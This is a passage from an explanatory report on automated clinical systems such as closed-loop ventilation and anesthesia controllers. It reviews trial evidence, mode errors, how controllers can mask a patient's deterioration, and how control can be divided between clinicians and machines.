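|---|---|---|
| Ventilator-free days, median | 16.7 | 16.3 |
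| Deaths by day 28 | 37.2% | 36.5% |
| Time on the ventilator, survivors | 3.3 days | 2.6 days |
| Severe hypoxemia (very low blood oxygen) | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| Rescue treatment, mainly turning patients face down | 14.4% | 20.3% |

The trial found no significant difference in ventilator-free days (odds ratio 0.91, confidence interval 0.77 to 1.06). The median was slightly higher with the closed loop, but the odds ratio compares the whole range of outcomes. It presumably favors conventional ventilation because deaths and survivors' time on the ventilator were both slightly higher with the closed loop.

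Results for severe hypoxemia and rescue treatment favored the closed loop, but neither difference was statistically significant after the investigators corrected for testing many outcomes, which makes a chance difference more likely. Staff also knew which mode each patient was in, which could have influenced their decisions to turn patients face down. A real reduction in hypoxemia would matter, but another trial would need to confirm it.

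Ventilation quality was the one secondary outcome that clearly favored closed-loop ventilation. The protocol classed each breath as optimal, acceptable or critical by its size, the airway pressure, exhaled carbon dioxide and blood oxygen. The odds of a breath being in a better category were 1.5 times as high with the closed loop, and 26.9 percent of breaths were critical, compared with 45.0 percent under conventional ventilation.

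But only about 13 percent of patients, roughly 156 people, had enough data for this analysis, which required a recording device on the ventilator, and they may not represent the rest. Two of the four measures are also ones the controller tries to keep on target, so using them to judge it is circular, like judging an anesthesia controller by its own brain-activity index. The better scores show that the controller worked as intended, but they did not lead to more ventilator-free days. A benefit limited to patients with the sickest lungs might not have shown up, however, because more than half the patients in the trial needed ventilation after cardiac arrest or for a neurological problem.

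### Does it add nothing, or match the experts?

A hospital with experienced staff and good protocols could reasonably conclude that INTELLiVENT-ASV would not get its patients off the ventilator sooner. The Bottom Line accepts this but suggests that automation could help where staff are scarce. The trial compared the system with care from clinicians interested enough in ventilation to study it. The Bottom Line argues that if the system can match their care, it might do better than the care in a unit where nobody has time to check each patient's readiness three times a day.

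ACTiVE can't provide the evidence this argument needs because it did not test closed-loop ventilation with fewer or less experienced staff. Both groups had the same expert staff, who could override the ventilator at any time and followed the same rules for sedation and removing the breathing tube. A trial in understaffed units could provide that evidence.

ACTiVE also did not establish that the machine matches the experts. PubMed labels it an equivalence trial, but Botta and colleagues designed it to show superiority. To demonstrate equivalence, investigators must choose in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. The ACTiVE protocol sets no such margin. Survivors in the closed-loop group spent 0.7 days longer on the ventilator, with an interval from about zero to 1.4 days. With a margin of one day, this result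 would not have shown equivalence. For deaths, the interval includes a hazard up to 25 percent higher with the closed loop.

The trial may also have been less sensitive than planned. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,200 patients to detect a difference of 1.5 ventilator-free days, assuming a standard deviation of 9 days. The actual standard deviation was probably larger, because more than a third of patients in each group died and so had no ventilator-free days, while about a quarter had more than 26. A larger spread would make the trial's failure to find a difference weaker evidence that the two groups had similar outcomes.

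Earlier trials of automated weaning had been more encouraging. Rose, Schultz and colleagues (2025), in *Automated versus non-automated weaning for reducing the duration of mechanical ventilation*, reviewed 62 trials with 5,052 patients and found that automated systems probably shorten ventilation by 24 percent. Cochrane's plain-language summary of the review, *Can automated systems reduce the time people spend on breathing machines*, gives the reduction as about 1.7 days for adults. Patients on automated systems also needed the breathing tube put back less often, but there was little or no difference in deaths. The searches ended in early 2024, so the review does not include ACTiVE.

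The average covers 11 different systems, and results varied widely between trials. NEJM Clinician points out that most of the trials were small or took place in units with variable practices, where a system that continually checks readiness can more easily improve on what staff do. That could explain why the benefit disappeared in ACTiVE. But an older Cochrane review, *SmartCare™ versus non-automated weaning strategies*, found the opposite pattern for another weaning system, which seemed to save more time when the comparison group followed a protocol. The quality of ordinary care is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for the conflicting results.

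The 2026 trial SAVE-O2 AI offers some support for automation where staff can't check often. It tested automatic oxygen delivery through a mask or nasal tube in 300 hospital patients who were not on ventilators. According to Critical Care Reviews, patients spent 85 percent of the time in the target oxygen range with the device and 63 percent when staff adjusted the flow, typically every one to two hours in intensive care and every four to eight hours on ordinary wards. Although the trial's name includes "AI", the device seems to be a classical controller that responds to trends in blood oxygen.

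The gain was 28 percentage points when measured with the device's own oximeter but 14 when measured with the hospital's separate one. The trial showed no improvement in respiratory failure, length of stay or deaths. In one sleeping patient, a poor oximeter signal led the device to raise the flow to its maximum of 15 liters a minute, and the patient had a nosebleed.

### Fewer adjustments, but not always fewer alarms

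Automation could save nurses work even if it leaves patients' outcomes unchanged. Two studies of INTELLiVENT-ASV counted staff actions at the ventilator. *Comparative analysis of fully automated vs. conventional ventilation in postoperative cardiac surgery* (van Haren, Nabben and colleagues, 2025) used data from a trial that randomized 220 patients, covering at most the first three hours of ventilation after heart surgery.

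| Measure | Automated | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Critical alarms per hour | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Manual changes to control ventilation, per hour | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Manual interventions to manage alarms, per hour | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Nurses' acceptance score, out of 10 | 8.0 | 7.0 |

Nurses intervened about two fewer times an hour with the automated mode. They rated it more useful than conventional ventilation but no easier to use.

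The oxygen study by Botta and colleagues compared automated and manually adjusted ventilation in the same 53 intensive care patients, for three hours each. The automated mode changed the oxygen concentration or end-expiratory pressure a median of 32 times per patient. Manual changes fell from a median of two to zero. Oxygen-related alarms rose from an average of 1.4 per patient to 6.9, and their average total duration tripled to 6.6 minutes.

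The automatic changes did not improve oxygenation. On average, 45.9 percent of breaths were in the optimal zone with either kind of ventilation. To count as optimal, a breath needed a suitable combination of oxygen share and end pressure as well as a good blood oxygen level. Judged by blood oxygen alone, more than 80 percent of breaths were optimal on average in both modes. The patients were mostly stable, so the controller had little opportunity to respond faster than a nurse.

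Botta and colleagues suggest that some of the extra alarms have no counterpart in conventional ventilation. For example, the automated mode sounds an alarm when it has raised the oxygen share past a high threshold or when the oxygen controller switches off. Such alarms can be a nuisance, but they also alert the nurse that the machine is near its limit or has returned part of the control to staff. Silencing them to reduce noise would make that handoff harder to notice. The heart surgery study found no rise in the overall number of alarms, perhaps because it counted critical alarms of all kinds in a different group of patients.

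The results come largely from units experienced with the system. In the oxygen study, 37 of the 53 patients were already on INTELLiVENT-ASV before the study began, and all the staff had extensive experience with the system. One of the study's investigators, who also helped design ACTiVE, worked part-time for Hamilton Medical during 2022. A Dutch public body funded ACTiVE, and under the trial's protocol the company has no role in the design or reporting.

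### What staff know about the patient

Hamilton Medical advertises that the mode turns the clinician "from a knob-turner into a supervisor." Clinicians also learn about the patient by turning the knobs. A nurse who has raised the oxygen three times during a night knows that the patient's lungs are getting worse. If the ventilator makes those changes, the nurse has to look for them, because the blood oxygen reading can stay steady while the lungs deteriorate.

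Fewer adjustments could also improve a nurse's knowledge of the patient. A nurse who no longer has to correct the settings every half hour might spend that time examining the patient, reading the trends on the screen or talking with the family. Whether nurses do this probably depends on how many other patients they have and how well the display summarizes what the ventilator has changed.

Neither substudy measured this knowledge. Van Haren and colleagues asked nurses what they thought of the system, and Botta and colleagues counted changes and alarms. The outcomes of ACTiVE concerned the patients and their ventilation. Botta and colleagues report that no study had specifically examined staff workload in relation to ventilation, so it is uncertain even whether fewer adjustments mean less work. A follow-up to the heart surgery trial, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *I-ASV in Cardiac Surgery (POSITiVE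 II)* lists as enrolling, aims to compare nurses' workload.

Workload and knowledge can change independently, so researchers would have to measure both. They could cover the screen at a random moment and ask the nurse for the current oxygen concentration and end-expiratory pressure, which controllers are running, and whether the patient needs more support than four hours ago. Comparing the answers with the ventilator's log would show whether nurses using the automated mode know more or less about their patients than nurses who set the ventilator themselves.

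## Mode errors and missed deterioration in hospitals

Few hospitals have anything like a cockpit voice recorder. When a clinician loses track of what a machine is doing, the only record may be a short report that someone chose to write, and many errors presumably go unrecorded because a colleague corrects them in time. The evidence is mainly individual cases, incident reports and small simulator studies. Clinicians clearly make mode errors with ordinary devices, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how often.

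### Ordinary devices, wrong modes

One of the clearest hospital mode errors happened on a screen for ordering medication. The Incidental Economist's *Our safer, yet imperfect, automated systems* discusses the physician Robert Wachter's account of a child who survived an overdose at the University of California, San Francisco. The child's doctor typed a dose in milligrams while the screen was set to milligrams per kilogram, so the software multiplied the number by the child's weight. The same entry would have produced the right order if the screen had been set to milligrams.

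An infusion pump's drug setting is also a mode, because the same dose or target produces a different flow for each drug. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care* (Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues, 2016) describes a syringe pump that ran too slowly because a nurse had programmed it for propofol when it contained remifentanil. The staff's main clue was that the first remifentanil syringe lasted for hours despite high infusion rates. When they looked more closely, they found the word "propofol" in small type on the display. The syringe label correctly read remifentanil, so checking only the label would not have revealed the error.

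The staff in that case did not notice which setting was active, but operators using unfamiliar equipment may not know what a mode does. Schulz and colleagues also describe a patient who arrived in intensive care with several pumps. One was a model for intravenous anesthesia that now held a catecholamine, a drug that stimulates the heart and blood vessels. The staff there did not know this type of pump, and the patient accidentally received a large dose all at once. Schulz and colleagues infer that someone misunderstood the pump's operating mode, although the incident report does not list the button presses that would confirm this.

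During heart surgery, while a heart-lung machine supplies the patient with oxygen, the anesthesiologist can leave the ventilator in standby and silence the alarms that would sound because the patient isn't breathing. Someone has to restart the ventilator when the patient comes off the heart-lung machine. An anesthesiologist who mistakenly believes the ventilator is already running won't restart it, which is an error of omission. If the alarms are still off, the first sign may be a fall in blood oxygen, which happens some time after the patient should have started receiving breaths again.

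Anesthesia machines also have a switch between hand and machine ventilation. In one position, the clinician squeezes a bag to push gas into the lungs, and in the other, the ventilator pushes it. On some older machines, turning on the ventilator and moving the switch were separate steps. A clinician could start the ventilator, hear it cycling and not realize that the switch was still set to the bag, so the patient was getting no breaths. Newer machines often combine the two steps in one control.

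A clinician who changes hospitals may have to relearn ventilator modes under new names. Several makers sell a mode in which the ventilator adjusts its pressure from breath to breath to deliver a chosen volume. Dräger calls it AutoFlow, Getinge PRVC, Hamilton Medical APV and Medtronic VC+. Similar names can also refer to different things. Dräger's BIPAP is a mode used mainly for patients with a breathing tube, while BiPAP is a Philips Respironics brand of machines that usually support breathing through a mask.

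*Patient Safety Alert 3*, from the US patient safety organization AMC PSO, warns that clinicians may not know how the default ventilator settings on their anesthesia machines were chosen, and raises the question of what happens when a vendor changes them. After such a change, the front panel looks the same but the machine starts up with different settings. Layouts also differ between models, so an anesthesiologist who presses the place where one model has its alarm-silence button might start the shutdown sequence on another.

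These ventilator hazards follow from how the machines work, but it is hard to say how often they harm patients. None of the 18 cases that Schulz and colleagues describe in detail involves a ventilator left in standby, a ventilation switch in the wrong position or a misunderstood mode name.

### Two hundred incident reports

Schulz and colleagues drew those 18 cases from a review of 200 reports to a voluntary German system from April to November 2013. They wanted to know how often poor situation awareness contributed to an incident. Situation awareness means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. For each report, two experts identified the critical action or omission and judged whether poor awareness had led to it. They found an awareness error in 163 reports, or 81.5 percent.

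Schulz and colleagues compare their results with an earlier analysis of 143 reports from aviation. The table gives the hospital results as shares of the 163 errors so that both sets are on the same basis.

| Type of awareness error | Hospital reports | Aviation reports |
|---|---|---|
| Perception (missing or misreading information) | 46.6% | 76.3% |
| Comprehension (misunderstanding it) | 38.7% | 20.3% |
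| Projection (misjudging what comes next) | 14.7% | 3.4% |

Clinicians seem to have misunderstood information more often than pilots did. Schulz and colleagues suggest this may be because hospital staffing is less standardized and anesthetists have to decide which monitors each patient needs, whereas pilots always have the same instruments. But the breakdown by type of error is less reliable than the total, because the experts initially agreed on whether there had been an awareness error in 90 percent of cases, but on its type in only 67 percent.

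The 81.5 percent figure covers more than mode confusion. It includes a doctor who did not hear a pager, a surgeon's body compressing an infusion line under the drapes, and a mix-up between two similar infusion bags. Every report began with something going wrong, so the figure doesn't measure how often clinicians misjudge a situation on an ordinary day. The experts also knew how each case had turned out, which makes it easier to see what someone should have noticed.

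Voluntary reports are also an uneven sample. Schulz and colleagues cite evidence that clinicians are less likely to file them after emergencies or severe complications that could lead to a lawsuit. They found no link between awareness errors and the involvement of a medical device, but they did not analyze closed-loop devices separately. Their review is therefore good evidence that misperception and misunderstanding are common in reported incidents, but it shows almost nothing about how clinicians supervise a controller.

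### The switches that automated anesthesia still needs

Closed-loop anesthesia also requires the anesthesiologist to switch modes by hand. The controller manages the drugs during surgery, but the anesthesiologist uses other modes to put the patient to sleep and to end the anesthetic. Ito, Mitarai and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of surgery start for automated anesthesia using draping detection*, argue that researchers have largely overlooked the task of switching, which comes when the anesthesiologist may also be securing the patient's position, giving antibiotics and recording the start of anesthesia.

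A controller that receives only vital signs can't time the switch, because the patient's blood pressure and brain activity don't indicate that the surgeon is about to cut. The official start time in the anesthesia record comes too late, since the painkiller dose has to rise before the incision.

The staff's final safety check comes only one or two minutes before the incision, which leaves too little time for the drug to reach the required level. Ito and colleagues looked for an earlier cue in ceiling-camera videos of 110 laparoscopic operations at Kyoto University Hospital. They timed five staff actions and found that draping, when surgeons cover the patient with sterile sheets, came closest to the incision. It began a median of 7.7 minutes beforehand, compared with 10.8 minutes for the surgeons' return from washing their hands.

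The team then built a draping detector from learned models. One finds the operating table in the picture, and another uses the average color of that area to classify whether blue drapes cover the patient. The software reports draping after about ten consecutive seconds of positive results. It detected draping in 95 of 96 videos, with a median error of 19 seconds, but the standard deviation was 166 seconds, so some errors were much larger. Ito and colleagues had excluded operations with transparent drapes or an obstructed view of the table.

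Even perfect detection of draping would not predict the time of the incision precisely. In a quarter of the operations, the surgeon cut less than 5.9 minutes after draping began, and in another quarter, more than 9.7 minutes after. If a machine always increased the painkiller dose at draping, some patients would get the higher dose several minutes early, and their blood pressure might fall before the incision. Ito and colleagues tested the detector only on recordings, so the study does not show how it would affect patients or the anesthesiologist's workload.

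Automatic switching would protect against forgetting to turn on the controller, which was also a risk in the Lille trial, but the anesthesia machine would then change mode without a command. An anesthesiologist who had just set a dose by hand might not notice that the controller had taken over.

### How a steady reading can hide a worsening patient

A clinician can know which mode a machine is in and still miss that the patient is deteriorating. If a closed-loop system keeps blood pressure steady by giving more and more of a drug, the low-pressure alarm, which might have been the first warning of bleeding, does not sound. This is called masking. Joosten, Rinehart and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-assisted Individualized Hemodynamic Management*, warn that vasopressors may hide a shortage of blood volume, which can leave organs with too little blood flow.

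In this example, the patient and all the numbers are invented. The patient is losing 20 milliliters of blood a minute. Every 100 milliliters lost lowers blood pressure by 2 mmHg, and every additional 0.01 micrograms per kilogram per minute of norepinephrine raises it by 1 mmHg. The target is 75 mmHg, the alarm sounds at 65, and the pump can give at most 0.25 micrograms per kilogram per minute. A real patient would respond less predictably.

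| Minutes | Blood lost | Pressure if the dose stays fixed | Pressure with the loop | Dose with the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 ml | 75 | 75 | 0.05 |
| 25 | 500 ml | **65 (alarm)** | 75 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 1,000 ml | 55 | 75 | 0.25 (limit) |
| 75 | 1,500 ml | 45 | **65 (alarm)** | 0.25 (limit) |

With a fixed dose, the alarm sounds after 25 minutes, when the patient has lost half a liter of blood. The loop delays the alarm by 50 minutes, during which the patient loses another liter. By then the pump has also reached its limit, so the loop has already used the extra drug that could have given the anesthesiologist more time.

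With the loop running, someone watching only the pressure would miss the bleeding, but the rising dose is a sign of it. An alarm set to sound when the dose had doubled would go off after 12.5 minutes, half the time the pressure alarm took without a loop. By then the patient would have lost 250 milliliters. An attentive anesthesiologist might notice the bleeding even sooner from the heart rate or the surgical field.

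Raising the dose by hand would also keep the pressure alarm from sounding, but a clinician would have to decide on each increase. In the trial by Joosten, Rinehart and colleagues, a controller that combined PID with rules changed the norepinephrine rate more than 1,000 times per operation, while clinicians adjusting it by hand made a median of 15 changes. A supervisor cannot follow a thousand small changes, so they need to see the trend in the rate.

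The same trial offers some reassurance that a pressure loop need not lead clinicians to neglect blood loss. A second system monitored how much blood the heart pumped with each beat and advised the anesthesiologist when to give fluid. Patients in the computer-assisted group lost more blood than the others, yet they received over 40 percent less norepinephrine and had better blood flow. But with only 19 patients in each group and fluid advice available, the trial can't show what would happen with the pressure loop alone.

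Automatic oxygen control can also mask a baby's deterioration. Nair, Loganathan and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Oxygen Delivery in Neonatal Intensive Care*, explain that a premature baby's blood oxygen may fall because of an infection. A controller that gives more oxygen can restore the reading while the infection gets worse. It may also give oxygen when the baby has stopped breathing and needs stimulation or breathing support.

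In Nair and colleagues' unit in Middlesbrough, England, nurses watch the trend in the amount of oxygen the machine is giving and alert the medical staff if it rises by more than 5 percent. This is the same idea as the dose alarm in the bleeding example, but Nair and colleagues give no figures on whether it helps staff recognize illness sooner. *Feasibility and reliability of an automated controller of inspired oxygen concentration* calls for similar alarms for adults on ventilators. *Closed-Loop Control for Fluid Resuscitation* recommends that a fluid controller alert the clinician when the patient does not respond to fluid as expected.

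Few cases of masking have been reported, but this is weak evidence that masking is rare. Kaltsogianni, Dassios and colleagues (2022) surveyed all 196 UK neonatal units in 2021 for *Survey of closed-loop automated oxygen control systems in neonatal intensive care units*, and 98 percent responded. Nineteen used automated oxygen control. These units reported one case in which it had masked drops in blood oxygen, and two in which it gave too much oxygen because a sensor had slipped or the baby had moved. The survey did not count how many babies the units had treated, so a rate can't be calculated from these cases. Staff also can't report masking that they never discover.

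### Experiments on supervision

The FDA warns that users who interact less with a patient and a device may not fully understand the state of either. Automated record keeping partly tests this, because it removes one routine reason to look at the monitor. In *Comparison of the Effects of Automated and Manual Record Keeping*, Tse, Li and colleagues (2020) randomized 20 anesthetists at a Hong Kong hospital to keep records by hand or with a system that copied vital signs automatically. Each took over the anesthesia for 45 minutes during a simulated leg amputation.

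To test vigilance, the researchers had the anesthetists detect six sounds from a suction tube. They also telephoned each anesthetist during the case to ask nine questions, such as what was most likely causing the patient's low blood pressure.

| Measure | Automated records | Manual records |
|---|---|---|
| Suction sounds detected, average | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Questions answered correctly, median | 88.9% | 88.9% |
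| Mental workload, out of 100 | 34.2 | 46.7 |
| Share of coded task time spent entering records | 26.0% | 33.7% |
| Completeness of the record, median | 100% | 75% |

Automation reduced the workload and produced more complete records. Practice may explain some of the difference in workload, because trainee anesthetists at the hospital normally used the automated system and the manual group needed to be taught how to keep records by hand.

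Tse and colleagues consider their situation awareness result inconclusive because they calculated that the study had little power to detect a difference. Yet they conclude that automated records did not compromise vigilance. That conclusion is too strong for a study with ten people in each group. The scores varied so widely that the true difference in vigilance could be up to about 30 percentage points in either direction.

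The system also left every treatment decision to the anesthetist, who still needs to look at the blood pressure to choose the next dose, even without having to write it down. A closed loop takes over many of these decisions, so its effect on awareness could be quite different.

Rinehart, Alexander and colleagues (2011) came closer to testing this in *Fluid resuscitation based on dynamic predictors of fluid responsiveness*. They asked 20 anesthesiology residents and faculty to manage a simulated patient who lost 2 liters of blood in 20 minutes. A week later, the participants repeated the case, but a closed-loop controller that adapted to the patient secretly gave the fluids. The researchers ignored any fluids the participants ordered and entered only the blood pressure drugs they ordered.

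The closed loop gave fluid earlier than the participants had when they worked alone. In the second session, the participants had reason to believe they controlled the fluids when they did not, so the experiment created a form of mode confusion. But Rinehart and colleagues tested the algorithm, not whether the participants noticed that their orders had no effect. Because the controller was secret, we also can't infer from the results how well clinicians supervise one they know about.

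In *A Pilot Study Assessing a Closed-Loop System for Goal-Directed Fluid Therapy*, by contrast, anesthesiologists knew when the controller proposed a dose of fluid and could refuse it. During abdominal surgery, they accepted 80 percent of the proposed doses. The researchers had expected acceptance above 95 percent in at least 17 of the first 19 patients, but it fell below that level in 8, and the researchers stopped enrolling patients.

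The refusals suggest that the anesthesiologists were not simply deferring to the machine, although some refusals may have been wrong. Each proposal also gave them a reason to think about the patient, which a loop that acts without approval would not. The blood pressure trials pooled by Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues can't show how well clinicians supervise such a loop, because a clinician could lose track of both the machine and the patient without affecting any of the pooled outcomes.

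## Dividing control between expert and machine

In the fluid therapy pilot study, anesthesiologists could refuse any dose the controller proposed. If a controller gives doses without approval, they have to notice what it did and correct it afterwards. Designers can use either arrangement or combine the expert's commands with the machine's. The best choice depends on how often the expert and the machine are each wrong and how much time the expert has.

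### Advise, ask, wait for a veto or act

The usual way to rank these arrangements is a ten-level scale that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978). Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, gives a simplified version. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. The middle levels matter most when time is short. The table applies them to a hypothetical machine that sounds an alarm when it predicts a dangerous fall in blood pressure and can inject a drug to prevent it.

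| Arrangement | Level | After an alarm, the machine | If the anesthesiologist does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 4 | Suggests a dose | The patient gets no dose |
| Act after approval | 5 | Prepares the dose and waits for a button press | The patient gets no dose |
| Act unless vetoed | 6 | Announces the dose and gives it after 10 seconds | The patient gets the dose |
| Act and report | 7 | Gives the dose at once and reports it | The patient gets the dose |

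If the operator does nothing, the machine acts at level 6 but not at level 5. If the machine can work at either level, the two are modes, and an anesthesiologist who thinks it is at level 6 when it is at level 5 will make a mode error by waiting for a dose that the machine won't give without approval. Level 5 is also the highest level that satisfies Inagaki's principle of human-centered automation, that the operator must always keep the final authority.

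A single level of automation rarely describes a whole machine. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed that designers choose a level separately for collecting information, analyzing it, deciding what to do and doing it. The imaginary machine collects and analyzes blood pressure readings automatically at all four levels in the table. The levels differ only in who decides and acts.

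A machine could also complete an action that the operator has begun. In 1995, the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, applied maximum thrust to climb away from a mountain but left the speed brakes out, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki suggests that automation could reasonably have retracted the brakes, because it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting maximum thrust and speed brakes at once.

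### Mixing the two commands

A common formula for shared control is

u = (1 − a) × operator input + a × machine input

where u is the resulting command and a is the machine's share of the authority, from 0 to 1. Suppose a shared-control version of the propofol pump has a controller that calls for 8 milligrams per kilogram per hour, while the anesthesiologist wants the patient to get 4.

| Machine's share (a) | Rate if the anesthesiologist sets 4 | Setting needed to get 4 | Rate if the machine's share then drops to 0 |
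|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 7 | Impossible (−8) | – |

As a rises, the anesthesiologist has to set the dial further below the rate they want. When a is above 0.5, they can't get a rate of 4, and at 1 the dial does nothing. The last column shows another danger, which is that an anesthesiologist who has turned the dial to zero to offset the controller will leave the patient without propofol if the controller drops out. A driver pushing against a steering motor will similarly swerve if the motor suddenly cuts out.

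Blending the two inputs can also be worse than following either one. If a driver steers left around an obstacle and the machine steers right, weighting them equally sends the car straight into the obstacle.

Many systems change how they divide control as they run. *Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025) describes the usual method, in which the machine predicts the operator's goal and takes a larger share of control the more confident it is. A confident but wrong prediction therefore takes authority away from an operator who is trying to do something else. The changing share also means that the same hand movement has different effects at different times. This is the defining property of a mode, but here the modes form a continuous range and usually have no labels.

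Faulty assistance can undermine the rule meant to limit it. Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, consider an aircraft that adds the machine's command to the pilot's and regulates the assistance according to the pilot's workload. Bad assistance changes how the aircraft moves and therefore the pilot's workload, so the system may keep allowing it. Their remedy is to run a model of the same pilot flying without assistance. The software derives the workload limits from this model and restricts how far the real flight can depart from it. Switching the assistance off always satisfies these limits. At each moment, the software applies the permitted assistance closest to what the automation requested.

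The limits held steady in simulations of an F-16 with four kinds of severely faulty assistance, but those simulations used a mathematical model of the pilot. The method also assumes that the pilot can keep the aircraft stable alone, so withdrawing the machine is always safe, which is a poor assumption for an anesthesiologist with the dial at zero.

### Shared against traded steering

Despite these problems, shared control is attractive because operators who keep their hands on the task may notice a failure sooner. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* tested this with 24 drivers in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. The car followed a prerecorded path at 50 kilometers per hour, and the drivers could only steer. In each automated trial, the path led toward a motorcyclist without warning, as if the automation had failed to detect the rider.

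Under shared control, the driver and the automation steered together throughout. Under traded control, the automation gave up steering when the driver turned the wheel with more than slight force, and began to take it back once the driver eased off for a second.

Drivers reacted about 1.3 standard deviations faster with shared control. They also needed less peak force and kept a longer time to collision, the time left before the car would have hit the motorcycle. Shared control did not reduce the conflict between the driver's and the automation's steering forces or make the car's path smoother.

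The difference in reaction time may be partly an artifact, because the researchers timed the driver's response from the start of opposing forces in one condition and from the transfer of authority in the other. They measured time to collision the same way in both conditions, so it is better evidence, but the difference there was smaller (about a third of a standard deviation, P = 0.03). The drivers were 23 to 36 years old, knew that the automation might fail, and met a failure in every trial, each of which lasted under two minutes. They therefore had little chance to become complacent, which is the problem that continuous involvement might help most to prevent. The researchers treat the results as preliminary.

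### A rule for who should act

Steering commands from the expert and the machine can be mixed, but an injection either happens or doesn't, so either the expert or the machine has to decide. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) compares the expected losses from human and machine errors, using how likely each error is, how serious its consequences are, and how often real failures occur.

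A simplified version for the blood pressure machine uses four invented numbers. Half of its alarms are true (p = 0.5). A missed hazard does 100 units of harm (M) and a needless injection does 5 (F). The expert recognizes every false alarm but responds to a true one in time with probability q.

If the machine acts on every alarm, it loses only on the false ones:

(1 − p) × F = 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 per alarm

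If the machine waits for the expert, the loss comes from true alarms that the expert answers too late:

p × (1 − q) × M = 0.5 × (1 − q) × 100

An expert who is in time 60 percent of the time loses 20 per alarm, eight times as much as the machine. One who is in time 99 percent of the time loses 0.5. The two arrangements are equal when

q = 1 − (1 − p) × F / (p × M) = 0.95

so the expert should decide only if they will be in time for more than 95 percent of true alarms. The break-even point depends heavily on how reliable the alarms are.

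| Share of alarms that are true | Expert should decide if in time for more than |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99.4% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 55% |
| 2% | Always |

With 2 percent true alarms, acting on every alarm costs 4.9 on average, and ignoring them all would cost only 2.

A veto can do better than either arrangement. Suppose the expert who responds in time in 60 percent of cases can cancel the injection during the 10-second wait. The machine then gives a needless dose only when the alarm is false and the expert responds too late, so the loss falls to 0.5 × 0.4 × 5 = 1. This holds only if the wait does no harm and the expert never cancels a dose the patient needs. If delays and mistaken vetoes together spoil more than 3 percent of the needed doses, it would be better for the machine to act at once.

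The expert can recognize false alarms only by using information the machine lacks. If a slipped sensor causes the alarm and the expert checks the same blood pressure reading, both will make the same mistake. An expert who relies only on that reading can never do better than the machine, and will do worse whenever they are late.

The calculation also starts from an alarm, so it leaves out hazards the machine fails to detect. Suppose the machine misses one hazard for every ten it detects. If an expert who must approve each dose stays alert enough to catch half of the missed hazards, while an expert who lets the machine act alone catches none, the break-even point falls from 95 to 90 percent. If answering alarms instead distracted the expert from the patient, the break-even point would rise.

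Finally, a machine that chooses actions relies on its designer's judgment of how bad each outcome would be, and an anesthesiologist may reasonably think that a needless dose is worse for a patient with a weak heart than the designer assumed.

### The last seconds before takeoff

The chance that an expert responds in time falls as the time available shrinks. Inagaki worked out the consequences for an engine failure during takeoff. Pilots are supposed to stop if the engine fails before the aircraft reaches a speed called V1, and otherwise to take off and make an emergency landing. Close to V1, they have only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide whether it justifies stopping and pull back the throttles.

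Inagaki's model allows for false alerts and for pilots who misunderstand the situation or hesitate. A burst tire or a bird strike can produce symptoms like those of a failed engine. Inagaki compared expected losses after an alert and proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide. The pilot should decide well below V1, but the computer should decide almost at V1 if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. Between those speeds, who should decide depends on the situation.

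This proof is about a model. To find the speed at which authority should pass to the computer, someone would have to estimate the costs and error rates for each aircraft and runway. More broadly, Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) write in a textbook chapter that automation should have control of a task when the human can't respond effectively in the time available.

Transferring the decision from the pilot to the computer during the takeoff run would also create a new risk of mode confusion. A pilot who believed the decision was still theirs might pull back the throttles just as the computer committed the aircraft to taking off.

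Inagaki considered keeping the pilot in charge and improving the display instead. The message "Engine failure" calls for opposite actions before and after V1, so the pilot has to interpret it. *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (Inagaki, Takae and Moray, 1999) found in an experiment that displaying "Go" or "Abort" worked better than a conventional display. But Inagaki reports that decisions were less accurate with the better display alone than when authority could pass between human and computer.

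### Who decides when control changes hands

When authority can shift between the expert and the machine, one of them or something else has to initiate the shift. The researcher William Rouse argued in 1988 that a person with enough spare attention to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task without it. On that view, the machine should sometimes step in without being told to.

Laboratory experiments that Inagaki reviews give some support both to letting the operator decide when to switch on automation and to letting the machine decide. In one from 1991, people managed resources more efficiently when they made the choice themselves. In another, from 1994, machine-initiated switching seemed better when workload could change abruptly. In a third, tired participants were less likely to switch on automation when they were supposed to. When a tracking task alternated between manual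 and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, the shortest cycles disrupted performance.

Operators might also reject a machine that can take authority from them. *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* (Itoh, Inagaki and Moray, 1999) treated acceptance as an open question and had people rate their trust in such a machine. The same researchers applied the idea to process control in a 2000 experiment. In a related computer simulation of a nuclear power plant emergency, Inagaki and two colleagues compared levels 5, 6 and 7. Level 6, in which the machine acts unless vetoed, finished the emergency procedure fastest, while level 7 gave the operator the least mental work. A designer would therefore have to decide whether speed or low mental workload matters more, and the simulation can't show whether real operators would use the veto well.

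More recent work tries to derive the moment of switching mathematically. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, assign a cost to each transfer and compare the expected future costs of human and machine control. When the machine is in control and has not asked for help, the human's attempt to take over succeeds only with some probability, which stands for how ready that person is to intervene. Taking over is worthwhile when

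expected saving from human control > cost of taking over / probability of intervening

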